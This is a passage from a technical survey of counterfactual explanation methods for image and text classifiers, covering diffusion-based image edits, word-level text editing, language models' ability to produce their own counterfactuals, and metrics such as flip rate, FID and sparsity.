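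ACE, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced in 2023, starts from an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to filter it so that the changes become more meaningful. It then finds where the pixels have changed most and redraws only those regions. The edits are small, sometimes too small to be useful. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Schrodi and colleagues found that ACE left many pictures almost untouched, so it was hard to see which features had mattered.

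All three methods need the classifier's gradient and a diffusion model trained on similar images. DVCE also needs the helper classifier, which must be trained on similar data.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes the photograph with noise once, in a ratio of 60 to 40, and revises that noisy image up to 15 times instead of descending through noise levels. After each revision, a separate network predicts the clean image in one step. Regions that the search has begun to edit stay editable, so a half-formed smile does not disappear when the mask moves. The search stops once the probability of the target class reaches 0.85.

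Diffusion edits generally involve a trade-off in how much noise to add. With 20% noise, FiRe flipped the classifier's answer for only 87.3% of smile photographs, because too much of the original image remained. With 80% noise, it flipped 99.9%, the same as with 40%, but the FID rose from 2.0 to 12.6.

FiRe made 1,000 edits of small CelebA photographs in 6.4 minutes, about a third of the time MaskDiME took. However, its clean-image network took 20.4 hours to train on four graphics processors. FiRe saves about 13 minutes per thousand edits, so it makes up its training time only after roughly 100,000 edits. The comparison favors FiRe more for a new kind of image, because MaskDiME would then need a new diffusion model too.

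### Reusing a general-purpose generator

Often no diffusion model exists for the right kind of image, and the data needed to train one is unavailable. LDCE, a method by Schrodi and colleagues, can use Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model trained on a wide range of pictures. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, so each step takes less computation and the edits change larger features rather than fine pixel detail. SCE-LITE-HQ (2026) also reuses pretrained generators.

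LDCE uses a text-to-image model to filter the classifier's gradient. The difference between the noise the model predicts with the words "bald eagle" and without them gives a direction towards more eagle-like pictures. For each small patch of the image, LDCE measures the angle between this direction and the classifier's gradient, and sets the gradient to zero where the angle is too large. The filter can therefore block changes from the classifier but cannot add new ones.

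The filter makes pictures more realistic but less likely to flip the classifier's answer. On ImageNet, it lowered the FID of the Stable Diffusion version from 38.0 to 21.0 and the flip rate from 98.5% to 84.4%. More worryingly, it may block the changes a researcher is looking for. For example, a classifier might recognise eagles by a photographer's watermark. Stable Diffusion probably doesn't associate that watermark with eagles, so the filter would tend to remove it from the explanation. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, and suggest generating several counterfactuals from different noise, since a feature missing from one may appear in another.

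Schrodi and colleagues also show how to follow up on a counterfactual. An ImageNet classifier had mistaken a young bald eagle for a kite, and the edit that corrected it gave the bird a white head and tail, which bald eagles develop only as they age. The researchers then collected photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, and the classifier got 88% of them wrong. Counterfactuals for an age classifier repeatedly added or removed glasses, so the researchers tested the effect of glasses with a prescribed edit, using an image editor that takes text instructions. Adding glasses to 50 young faces moved the output 7.6% towards "old", and removing them from 50 old faces moved it 8.7% towards "young".

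CLEAR, by Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, handles the conflict between classifier and generator more gently. It uses a flow model, a relative of diffusion models that directly predicts the direction $v$ in which the compressed image should move to become realistic. When the classifier's push $u$ points partly against $v$, CLEAR splits it into a part parallel to $v$ and a part at right angles, and weakens only the parallel part:

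$$\hat u=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\right)$$

CLEAR removes half of the opposing part when the cosine is −0.25 and all of it when the cosine is −0.5 or lower. If the two directions do not conflict, $\beta$ is zero and nothing is removed. On smile photographs, keeping the whole push gave a flip rate of 99.7% and an FID of 4.5. Removing the opposing part entirely gave a flip rate of 95.6% and an FID of 3.7, and the graded version gave 99.6% and 2.2.

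Compressing and restoring a picture also slightly alters regions that nobody meant to edit. CLEAR therefore finishes by pasting the original pixels back outside the edited region. This keeps the background unchanged, but the region chosen for editing may still be the wrong one.

### Deciding in advance where or what to change

A realistic edit can change so many parts of an image that readers can't tell which change affected the classifier's answer. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) give the example of a photograph of a jay that an earlier method turned into a bulbul. The edit changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption.

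RCSB fixes the region to be edited before the search begins. The task then becomes inpainting, or filling in a missing part of a picture, with the added condition that the classifier must give the new answer. If the label flips when only the head can change, then changing the head was enough to flip it. The user can draw the region by hand, or RCSB can choose it automatically. To do this, it estimates how much each pixel contributed to the original answer, adds up the estimates within small squares, and takes the highest-scoring squares until they cover, say, 10% of the picture.

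The generator starts from the photograph with a region removed rather than from pure noise, so the classifier's input always has an intact background. Just adding the classifier's gradient still worked badly. Sobieski and colleagues had to estimate clean images, smooth and rescale the gradient, and start with the region partly filled. Together these steps lowered the FID from 46.4 to 16.1 on a test that turned zebras into sorrels (reddish-brown horses).

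However, RCSB fixes only the location of the change. A new head may have a different colour, beak and eye, and any of these could have changed the classifier's answer. A search confined to the bird also cannot reveal whether the classifier relies on something outside it, such as the branch.

With C-VCE, by Oueslati and colleagues, the user chooses the concept instead. They add a concept layer to the diffusion model, in which each output is trained to predict one labelled property, such as "smiling" or "young". To edit a photograph, the user sets "smiling" to 1, which guides the model as it removes noise. A mask keeps the rest of the picture close to the original. An external classifier registered the intended change in 97.9% of smile edits, compared with 99.8% for a compressed-image version of DVCE, but C-VCE changed the pixels less. Because the concept layer belongs to the generator, the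 edits reflect what the generator has learned about smiles. To learn anything about another classifier, a researcher has to run that classifier on the edited images.

C-VCE also seldom produces combinations that are rare in its training data. When Oueslati and colleagues asked for beards on women, the edit succeeded in 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the version of DVCE. They treat this as a strength because the generator stays close to the data, but it can be a serious weakness when explaining a classifier. Beards and gender are confounded in CelebA, so the way to find out whether a gender classifier uses beards is to show it a woman with one.

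### Working from outputs alone

Someone who can only submit images to a classifier cannot use its gradients. TiME, published in 2024 by the same researchers as DiME and ACE, instead steers Stable Diffusion through its text input. It learns a sort of invented word for each class from images that the classifier has sorted, then edits a photograph by replacing one word with the other. On smiles in CelebA-HQ, a sharper version of CelebA, its edits flipped the classifier's answer 97.1% of the time, about as often as DiME's. On age, only 89.9% of edits flipped the answer, and face-recognition software recognised the same person in 79.3% of the edited pictures, compared with 95% or more for DiME and ACE. On street scenes, where the classifier decides whether a car should drive on or slow down, 81.8% of TiME's edits flipped the decision.

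Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, use outputs in a different way. Their method, DiDAE, turns each image into a list of numbers, $z$, with a pretrained model such as CLIP. It then fits a simple linear imitation of the classifier, $w^\top z$, whose sign gives the class. To flip the class by changing one component, with direction $v_k$, it adds

$$\delta=\frac{-2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k$$

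Adding $\delta$ turns $w^\top z$ into $-w^\top z$, so the imitation's answer always flips, and a diffusion model then draws the corresponding picture. But if the classifier hardly uses a component, $w^\top v_k$ is close to zero and $\delta$ becomes very large, perhaps too large for the diffusion model to draw the result.

DiDAE is fast because it does no search. For a classifier of blond hair on CelebA, it made about 12 counterfactuals a second, whereas DiME and ACE each took more than a minute to make one. Bender and Morik count a flip only if a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first, also flips, which excludes most adversarial changes. By this stricter standard, DiDAE succeeded in 42.0% of cases, ACE in 26.5% and DiME in 20.0%. The smooth counterfactual explorer, a slow method that smooths the classifier's gradients, reached 92.0%. The flip rates of 95% or more reported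 elsewhere for ACE and DiME are for a different classifier and task, but their lower rates here suggest that some of those flips may have been adversarial.

### Speed, flip rate and realism on the same photographs

Zeng and colleagues timed CLEAR, MaskDiME and DiME on 1,000 smile photographs from CelebA-HQ, using the same hardware.

| Method | Time relative to CLEAR | Flip rate | FID | sFID | Attributes changed |
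| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiME | 58.1 | 97.0% | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 |
| MaskDiME | 2.5 | 99.4% | 2.5 | 18.1 | 1.41 |
| CLEAR | 1 | 99.6% | 2.2 | 17.4 | 1.30 |

The last column is the average number of labelled facial attributes that changed. The column before it, sFID, corrects for FID's bias towards unchanged pixels. It splits the photographs in half, edits one half and compares it with the other. DiME scores eight times worse than CLEAR on FID, but only 1.6 times worse on sFID, so part of the apparent gain in realism comes from keeping more of the original picture. The methods have nearly the same flip rates.

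The ranking of methods changes with the task. In one test, the edits had to change a classifier's answer from zebra to sorrel (a type of horse) or the reverse. DiME succeeded on none of the photographs, and ACE succeeded on 47% or 81%, depending on how it measured distance. CLEAR succeeded on 99.9% with an FID of 24.3, while RCSB succeeded on 94.7% with a much better FID of 8.0.

Researchers disagree about whether some scores should be high or low. One common measure, S³, uses a separate network to compare each edited image with its original. In most papers, high similarity counts as good because an edit should be small, but Schrodi and colleagues count it as bad. In their comparison, the methods with the highest similarity tended to change the classifier's answer on the fewest images, and they take a low score as a sign that the edit changed something meaningful.

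### Choosing a method

The choice of method usually depends mostly on how much access one has to the classifier. If only its outputs are available, the options are TiME and DiDAE. If gradients are available, MaskDiME and CLEAR are sensible starting points when a suitable generator exists for that kind of image, and LDCE is a sensible one when none exists. RCSB is useful for testing a suspicion about one part of an image. StylEx takes more work, but it suits a long study of one classifier where the goal is a list of separate features.

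| Method | Access to the classifier | Tested on | Main cost | Is the changed concept named? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region swapping | Internal values | Birds, handwritten characters | One to two seconds per bird | No, only a region |
| StylEx | Gradient in training, then outputs | Faces, animals, leaves, retinas | A new GAN for each classifier | No, but people can usually name each coordinate |
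| MaskDiME | Gradient | Faces, street scenes and ImageNet, up to 512 × 256 pixels | A diffusion model for the image type | No |
| FiRe | Gradient | Faces and chest X-rays, up to 512 × 512 | 8 to 20 hours of training per dataset | No |
| LDCE | Gradient | Faces, pets, flowers and ImageNet, 256 × 256 | Slow steps, but no training with Stable Diffusion | No |
| CLEAR | Gradient | Faces and ImageNet, 256 × 256 | A pretrained flow model | No |
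| RCSB | Gradient | Faces and ImageNet, 256 × 256 | About ten times MaskDiME's memory | No, only a region |
| TiME | Outputs | Faces and street scenes, up to 512 × 256 | Learning the text input for each class | No |
| DiDAE | Outputs | Faces, synthetic squares | Training the picture-drawing model once | Yes, if labels exist |
| C-VCE | None for the edit itself | Faces | Training a generator with concept labels | Yes |

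## Editing text and querying language models

Words cannot change by small amounts as pixels can, so text methods must select which words to change and then find replacements that read naturally.

### Masking and refilling words

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) describes an early method that uses the classifier's gradient to choose which words to change and a language model, the "editor", to replace them. To train the editor, MiCE blanks out the words that matter most to a text's label, between 20% and 55% of the text, and has the editor restore them from the label and the remaining words. The editor learns which words go with "positive" and which with "negative". To explain a prediction, MiCE blanks out the most important words, gives the editor the opposite label, and runs the classifier on the refilled text. It uses a binary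 search to look for the smallest share of blanks that still flips the classifier's answer.

Suppose a classifier gives the invented ten-word review "The acting was wonderful, but the film was slow. 7/10" a probability of 0.80 of being positive. MiCE searches for how many words to blank out, between 0% and 55% of the text. It starts near the middle of that range and blanks out three words, "wonderful", "slow" and "7/10". The editor returns "The acting was fine, but the film was terrible. 2/10", and the probability falls to 0.05. Because the label has flipped, MiCE tries about half as many blanks, so only "7/10" is blanked out. The editor fills in "4/10", the probability falls to 0.35, and the label flips again. No smaller edit is possible, so MiCE returns this one as the explanation. It shows that changing the rating alone could flip the label, but not whether the classifier used the comment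 about the acting.

Ross and colleagues found a real case much like this. One review praised a film from start to finish, yet changing its rating from 7/10 to 4/10 made the classifier label it negative. To see how general this was, they took 902 edits that changed at most 5% of the text, and compared how often MiCE removed or inserted each word with how common the word was. When the target was "negative", the most over-represented deletions included 10/10, 8/10 and 7/10. This is good evidence that the classifier responds to ratings, but weak evidence of how often they decide the label, because keeping only the smallest edits favours anything that can flip a review's label by itself.

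MiCE flipped the classifier's prediction on all 5,000 film reviews, changing about 17% of the words on average. An untrained editor flipped 99.5% of the predictions but changed 36% of the words, so training mainly makes the edits smaller. People had edited 76 of the reviews to reverse their sentiment, and MiCE changed only about 30% of the words they had changed. This mismatch is not necessarily a fault, because MiCE edits a review to change the classifier's prediction rather than the review's meaning.

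### Choosing the type of edit

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built Polyjuice, which generates edits without consulting the classifier. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences, each labelled with one of eight types of change, such as negation, insertion, deletion or a change of quantity. A user can choose the type of change and mark its place with blanks. From "It is great for kids", Polyjuice can produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is scary for kids". Some of these edits flip a classifier's answer and others don't, and both kinds are informative.

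This makes Polyjuice suitable for prescribed edits. Wu and colleagues studied a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They took 895 pairs that the model had correctly labelled neutral and used Polyjuice to negate the second sentence. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the label to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, while replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so 93% of the time. Polyjuice chose the form of negation, so the two figures come from partly different sentences, and in some cases "contradiction" was the right answer. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the model associates "no" with contradiction.

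Polyjuice can also reveal behaviour that importance scores don't show. For a model that judged whether two questions were duplicates, SHAP gave the word "friend" little weight in "How do I help a friend who is in depression?", but replacing "friend" with "woman" changed the model's answer. Wu and colleagues selected edits like this, where the model's response conflicted with the SHAP weights, and asked 13 graduate students to predict the response. The students had already seen the weights and tried their own edits, but they were wrong 45% of the time, close to the error rate of guessing.

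### Instructed rewriting

Recent language models can edit text from a plain instruction, so researchers no longer need to train an editor. FIZLE, a 2024 method, prompts a model either to make a small edit that would change the label, or to identify the important words first and then change a few of them. FLARE, which *Truth or Twist?* (2025) describes, prompts the model to identify the features behind the label, then the words that express them, and then to change those words.

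The instruction can also specify an edit. For the invented review, it might be "Make the opinion of the acting negative and change nothing else." The language model returns "The acting was dreadful, and the film was slow. 7/10". If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.80 to 0.72, the edit shows that the classifier responds to the opinion of the acting, by eight percentage points on this review. A flip search would have discarded this edit because the label stayed the same.

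Even this short rewrite required changing "but" to "and" to make sense. It also leaves a 7/10 rating from a reviewer who hated the acting and found the film slow, and lowering the rating too would mix the effects of two changes. On longer texts, language models may also tidy the style, so some researchers compare two rewrites with each other instead of comparing a rewrite with the original.

### How the methods compare

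McAleese and Keane compared five flip-search methods in 2024, using BERT, a small language model, as the classifier. They used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 1,000 question-sentence pairs from a question-answering dataset, where the classifier decides whether the sentence contains the answer to the question. HotFlip uses gradients to find the word substitutions that change the output most, whether or not they read well. CLOSS uses a language model to generate plausible substitutes, then picks the most effective ones. They ran FIZLE with GPT-4 Turbo.

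| Method | Flip rate, films | Similarity, films | Perplexity, films | Flip rate, questions | Similarity, questions | Perplexity, questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, direct | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, important words first | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

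Similarity is 1 when the text is unchanged. Perplexity is low when GPT-2 can easily predict the words, which is a rough sign of natural writing. The methods with access to the classifier's gradient flipped more answers on the question task, while the language models wrote more natural text. Polyjuice's low flip rate is unsurprising because it was not designed to flip any particular prediction.

FIZLE's flip rate on questions may be low because GPT-4 Turbo failed to remove the answer from the sentence, or because removing it didn't change the classifier's prediction. The second would be a finding about the classifier, but the flip rate counts both as failures. CLOSS's 99% flip rate is also ambiguous, because some of its small edits may be closer to adversarial examples than to explanations.

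McAleese and Keane recommended combining gradients with language models, and several later methods do something similar. *FitCF* (2025) guides the edits with importance scores from gradients, SHAP and other methods. *iFlip* (2026) gives the language model feedback over several rounds, and found that both this feedback and early stopping were crucial to flipping the prediction.

### Editing the representation instead of the text

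Concepts that are spread over a whole text, such as a person's gender in a biography, are hard to change by editing the words. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, therefore change the list of numbers that a network such as BERT produces from the text, and pass the altered list to the classifier.

They split the representation $x$ into two parts. The first, $x^{\parallel}$, lies along the directions in which the representation varies with the concept $Z$. The rest, $x^{\perp}$, contains nothing that a linear formula could use to predict the concept. To set the concept to a new value $z$, they keep $x^{\perp}$ and replace $x^{\parallel}$ with the value one would expect in a text that has that $z$:

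$$x_{Z\leftarrow z}=\bigl(W(z)\,x^{\perp}+b(z),\;\;x^{\perp}\bigr)$$

The coefficients $W(z)$ and $b(z)$ come from a linear regression on real texts with the value $z$. Suppose each part is a single number, and a woman's biography has $x^{\parallel}=1$ and $x^{\perp}=2$. If the regression on men's biographies gives $x^{\parallel}=0.5\,x^{\perp}-3$, the male version has $x^{\parallel}=-2$ and keeps $x^{\perp}=2$. If the regression on women's biographies predicts $x^{\parallel}=0.8$ for this text, the remaining 0.2 is specific to the text, and the edit removes it as well as changing the gender. Comparing the computed male version with a computed female version, rather than with the original, avoids this problem.

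For a concept with $k$ values, the edit changes only $k-1$ of the representation's hundreds of directions, and it doesn't need a language model to write text. It also handles each value separately, whereas erasing a concept shows only its overall influence. But the method assumes that the concept is encoded linearly, and it is affected by confounding in the texts. If most nurses in them are women, the direction that separates women from men will also carry some information about nursing, so the edit may change the apparent occupation too. A person couldn't notice this mistake by reading, because the method produces no edited text.

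### When the model samples its answers

A large language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get different answers. Suppose a language model labels a review positive 60% of the time, and an edit has no effect at all. If a researcher runs each version once, the two answers will still differ with a probability of

$$0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6=0.48$$

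If the edit lowers the share of positive answers to 50%, they will differ with a probability of 0.50. One changed answer therefore says almost nothing about the edit. The individual effect is now the difference between two probabilities, here ten percentage points, and the researcher has to estimate both. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5}{100}}=0.07$$

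An effect of 0.10 is then hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.022.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, gives a theoretical justification for simply running the altered prompt again. If prompt $x$ produced answer $y$, the probability that prompt $x^*$ would have produced $y^*$ is

$$P^*(Y^*=y^*\mid Y=y,\,X=x,\,X^*=x^*)=P(Y=y^*\mid X=x^*)$$

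The formula does not depend on the original answer, because the random draw that produced it gives no information about what a different prompt would have produced. Anyone who can query the model can use this approach, but it is practical only when there are few possible answers, such as yes or no. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can use those directly instead of sampling.

Earlier methods reuse the same random draws for both prompts, which makes the second answer more likely to resemble the first. In the example, if the model labeled a review positive, the label would become negative after the edit with a probability of 0.50 under Beckers's approach, but only 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17, with shared draws. Beckers argues that this bias is useful for some purposes but hinders explanations, which need small changes to the input that lead to very different outputs. Both approaches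 give an average effect of ten percentage points, so the dispute matters mostly for claims about a single answer.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model output the most likely word each time, which removes most of the randomness. It also brings back the problem of thresholds, because an edit can shift the probabilities a good deal without changing the answer.

### Chains of small edits

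Prescribed edits require someone to choose the concepts. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) have the language model under study generate them. The model first classifies a set of texts. It then receives small batches drawn evenly from its predicted classes and lists concepts that distinguish those classes. It also labels which classes each concept supports in each text. In patient descriptions, for example, a headache might count towards both migraine and sinusitis. The procedure drops concepts that rarely appear or that support every class equally.

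Real texts contain few of the possible combinations of concepts, so the procedure creates texts with other combinations. Starting from "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light", it prompts a language model to weaken sensitivity to light as a sign of migraine and keep the other concepts fixed. The model might write "I feel a strong headache since this morning". The procedure accepts the new text only if the intended concept changed as requested and no more than one or two others changed. Otherwise it prompts the model again with an explanation of the failure, up to five times. The chain of edits then moves to the next concept and goes through the whole list 11 times. Finally, a causal discovery algorithm, which infers causal links from patterns of dependence, draws a graph connecting the concepts to each other and to the prediction.

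The acceptance test does not depend on whether the prediction flipped, which avoids the selection problem of searching only for edits that flip it. Each accepted pair of texts could also provide an individual effect, but Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues use the texts only to build the graph. The graph shows which concepts the algorithm identifies as direct influences on the prediction, but not how strong those influences are.

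Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested three models, including Gemini 2 Flash, on diagnosis, film reviews and choosing the better of two answers. For film reviews, the concepts linked directly to the prediction in the graph predicted it with 80% to 84% accuracy, compared with an average of 75% to 78% for other sets of concepts. This is weak evidence that the links are causal, because a concept's recorded value already includes the classes it supports according to the model, so some ability to predict the answer is built in. The same model also names the concepts, writes the edits and checks them, and the researchers acknowledge that its errors may carry through to the graph.

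### Can a model supply its own counterfactuals?

A simpler method is to ask a language model what would have changed its answer, and test the reply by running the altered input in a fresh conversation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. Each model read short descriptions built from two to four features, such as a person's age and education, and predicted an outcome, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible descriptions, so the researchers could run the model on every one and find the smallest change that actually flipped its answer.

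When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that changed their answer but altered the input far more than necessary. All of o3's suggestions flipped its answer, but on house prices they overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 42% of the largest possible distance. When o3 had to edit a house's features so that it would value the house above $1.5 million, 46% of its suggestions set every feature to its maximum: four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such extreme examples reveal almost nothing about where o3's answer changes.

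When asked for the smallest change, the models tended to change too little to flip the answer. On the income task, the average share of suggestions that flipped it fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found a smallest change that worked 15% of the time, up from 3% without the request. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

Randomness does not seem to explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. Arithmetic does not seem to explain them either, since o3 always identified the nearest of four options in a separate test. In 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. Its reasoning was often about the decision boundary of some external model instead. Explicitly instructing it to predict its own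 answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Results look more encouraging in a later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on inference between sentences. With a plain prompt, the smallest Llama model's edits flipped its own answer on 3% of film reviews, compared with 82% for the largest. For Qwen, the share rose from 17% to 94%. Across the two tasks, each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in this share.

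Kalyvas and colleagues call this flip rate "faithfulness", but a high rate doesn't require self-knowledge. In their prompt's example, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" is edited to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Almost any competent classifier would change its answer after this edit, whatever it relied on. Larger models may therefore score higher because they are better at writing and classifying reviews. Free text has too many possible edits to find the smallest one, so Kalyvas and colleagues could not test for overshooting the way Mayne and colleagues did. Neither study included the frontier models of late 2026, which may do better.

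Kalyvas and colleagues also had the model list the words behind its answer before editing them. The edits then fell on passages that people had marked as evidence 46% of the time on average, up from 40%. But they changed the model's answer only slightly more often, 63% of the time on average compared with 62%, and for the largest Qwen model on film reviews the rate fell from 94% to 83%.

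## Checking that an edit shows what the model uses

A high flip rate shows that a search works, but the edits it finds may still misrepresent the model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show two edits that make a classifier label an unsmiling face "smiling". One changes the mouth, and the other makes a watermark more opaque without changing the mouth. They call the watermark edit a "false" counterfactual because the person still isn't smiling, but it may be the more useful one. It suggests that the classifier learned a shortcut, a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. To rely on that conclusion, a researcher has to know that the classifier responds to watermarks in general, not just to something odd about this picture.

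### The usual checks

Researchers usually check whether the output changed, whether the change is small, whether it involves few concepts, and whether the result looks realistic.

The flip rate counts a probability of 0.51 for the new class the same as one of 0.99. Counterfactual transition (COUT) tracks how the probabilities change as the edit is applied. To compute it, one copies the changed pixels into the original picture in batches, largest changes first, and records the probability of each class along the way. COUT is the average probability of the new class minus that of the old one, so it runs from −1 to 1. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested DiME on age. It flipped the classifier's answer for 94.6% of photographs, with a COUT of −0.33. They concluded that the classifier had little confidence in its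 new answers, but a negative score could also mean that the answer flips only after nearly all the changed pixels are in place.

Researchers measure the size of an edit by adding up pixel differences or by using LPIPS, which compares the images' features inside a pretrained network and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. Papers usually treat lower scores as better, but any method can lower its score by editing less, and an unchanged image scores zero. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains deepfake detectors, therefore varies the strength of each method's edits and compares whole curves.

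These scores can also be misleadingly good when searches fail. In *Looking in the mirror* (2025), two methods that sometimes found no counterfactual had the best results for pixel distance, LPIPS and realism, perhaps because they failed on the photographs that needed the largest changes. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) stopped reporting closeness. They point out that many faint changes spread over a picture score well but give the user no information.

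Counting the concepts that changed requires another model to detect concepts in both pictures. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, compare the largest change with the average of the others:

$$\text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\text{average of the other changes}}{\text{largest change}}$$

If hair colour changes by 4 units, makeup and beard by 1 each, and glasses by 0, the sparsity is 1 − 0.67/4 = 0.83. The score leaves out any concept the detector doesn't cover. It also doesn't show that the most-changed concept caused the flip.

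The standard measure of realism is FID. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) gives the formula, in which $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the image features for the original photographs (F) and the counterfactuals (CF):

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_F-\mu_{CF}\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_F+\Sigma_{CF}-2\sqrt{\Sigma_F\Sigma_{CF}}\bigr)$$

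With a single feature, FID reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. It therefore compares whole sets of pictures, and a few ruined ones hardly affect it. If the feature has a standard deviation of 1, moving 1% of the pictures by 5 units raises FID by about 0.02, less than the 0.04 from moving every picture by 0.2.

A normalizing flow can score one picture at a time. It is a network $F$ that one can run backwards, trained to turn the latent vectors of real images into a simple bell-shaped distribution with density $p_0$. Because it is reversible, the density of any latent vector $z$ follows exactly:

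$$\log p(z)=\log p_0\bigl(F(z)\bigr)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right|$$

In *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) add this density, computed for the target class, to the search objective. They compared their method, PLACE, with two others on smile classification in CelebA, and all three changed the classifier's prediction for every photograph.

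| Method | Log density (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVISE | −1,909 | 443 | 0.95 |
| PLACE | −1,951 | 124 | 0.21 |
| CLARITY | −2,210 | 105 | 0.24 |

REVISE had the most "plausible" latent vectors and by far the least realistic pictures. One possible reason is that the flow scores the latent vector, while a separate decoder produces the picture. Another is that the point of highest density is often unlike typical samples. In a bell-shaped distribution with 500 dimensions, density peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 22 standard deviations from it.

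Even a perfect measure of a picture's realism wouldn't show which features the classifier uses. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that a poor-quality picture that correctly reveals those features is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't.

### The likeness to adversarial examples

Adversarial examples pass most of these checks. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations solve the same optimisation problem, finding the smallest change to the input that produces a chosen output.

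Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples and offered two ways to distinguish them. Adversarial methods tend to use distance measures that spread small changes over many pixels, and the images they produce lie outside the space of real images.

Browne and Swift reject both. Su and colleagues had shown that changing one pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify a picture. Such a change is sparse and visible, but it explains nothing. Adversarial images are also possible in the real world, since some still fool a classifier after they are printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

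Their own answer is that the difference lies in whether the changed features mean anything to people, as income does and the redness of one pixel doesn't. They imagine explaining why a network labelled a picture "building" by saying that it would have chosen "car" if an internal unit that responds to hubcaps had been at 0.87 instead of 0.32. They add that few units have such clear meanings, and give the example of one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

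This account explains well why researchers edit concepts instead of pixels, but it distinguishes the two kinds of edit by how they look to a person. An edit that makes sense to a person may flip the model's output for a reason other than the change that person sees.

### Realistic edits that exploit a quirk

Suppose a classifier's score for "blond" falls steadily as hair gets darker, but also dips below the threshold when one particular face has a certain shape of fringe. A search for the smallest edit that changes the classification may well find the fringe. The edited picture is realistic and the change is easy to name, but giving other people the same fringe doesn't affect their scores. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that such local irregularities are common even among realistic images, and that a generator alone can't prevent a search from exploiting them.

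The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) first trains a copy of the classifier to make the same predictions with fewer irregularities. The training uses blended pairs of images, adversarially altered images and softened labels, and the copy has smoother activation functions. SCE then edits the image by following the copy's gradient through a diffusion model, which keeps the picture realistic. At each step, it restores parts of the original image to keep the changes sparse. It stops only when the original classifier changes its prediction.

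SCE finds a different counterfactual for the same picture by blocking the directions it has already used. If a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first counterfactual removed the bow tie, the next one has to keep the bow tie and might remove the hat.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues checked each flip on a separately trained copy of the classifier, as Bender and Morik did, to catch flips that depend on quirks. They used three datasets with planted shortcuts. In one, a copyright tag accompanied smiles in CelebA photographs. In Square, a synthetic dataset, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, which was correlated with the brightness of the larger background. In the third, all the tissue samples with tumours came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. The "confirmed" columns give the share of all images whose edits flipped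 both the classifier and the copy.

| Method | Tag: flipped | Tag: confirmed | Square: flipped | Square: confirmed | Tissue: flipped | Tissue: confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | 34.0% | 19.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 56.5% | 16.5% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 11.0% | 31.9% | 9.1% | 93.0% | 41.5% |
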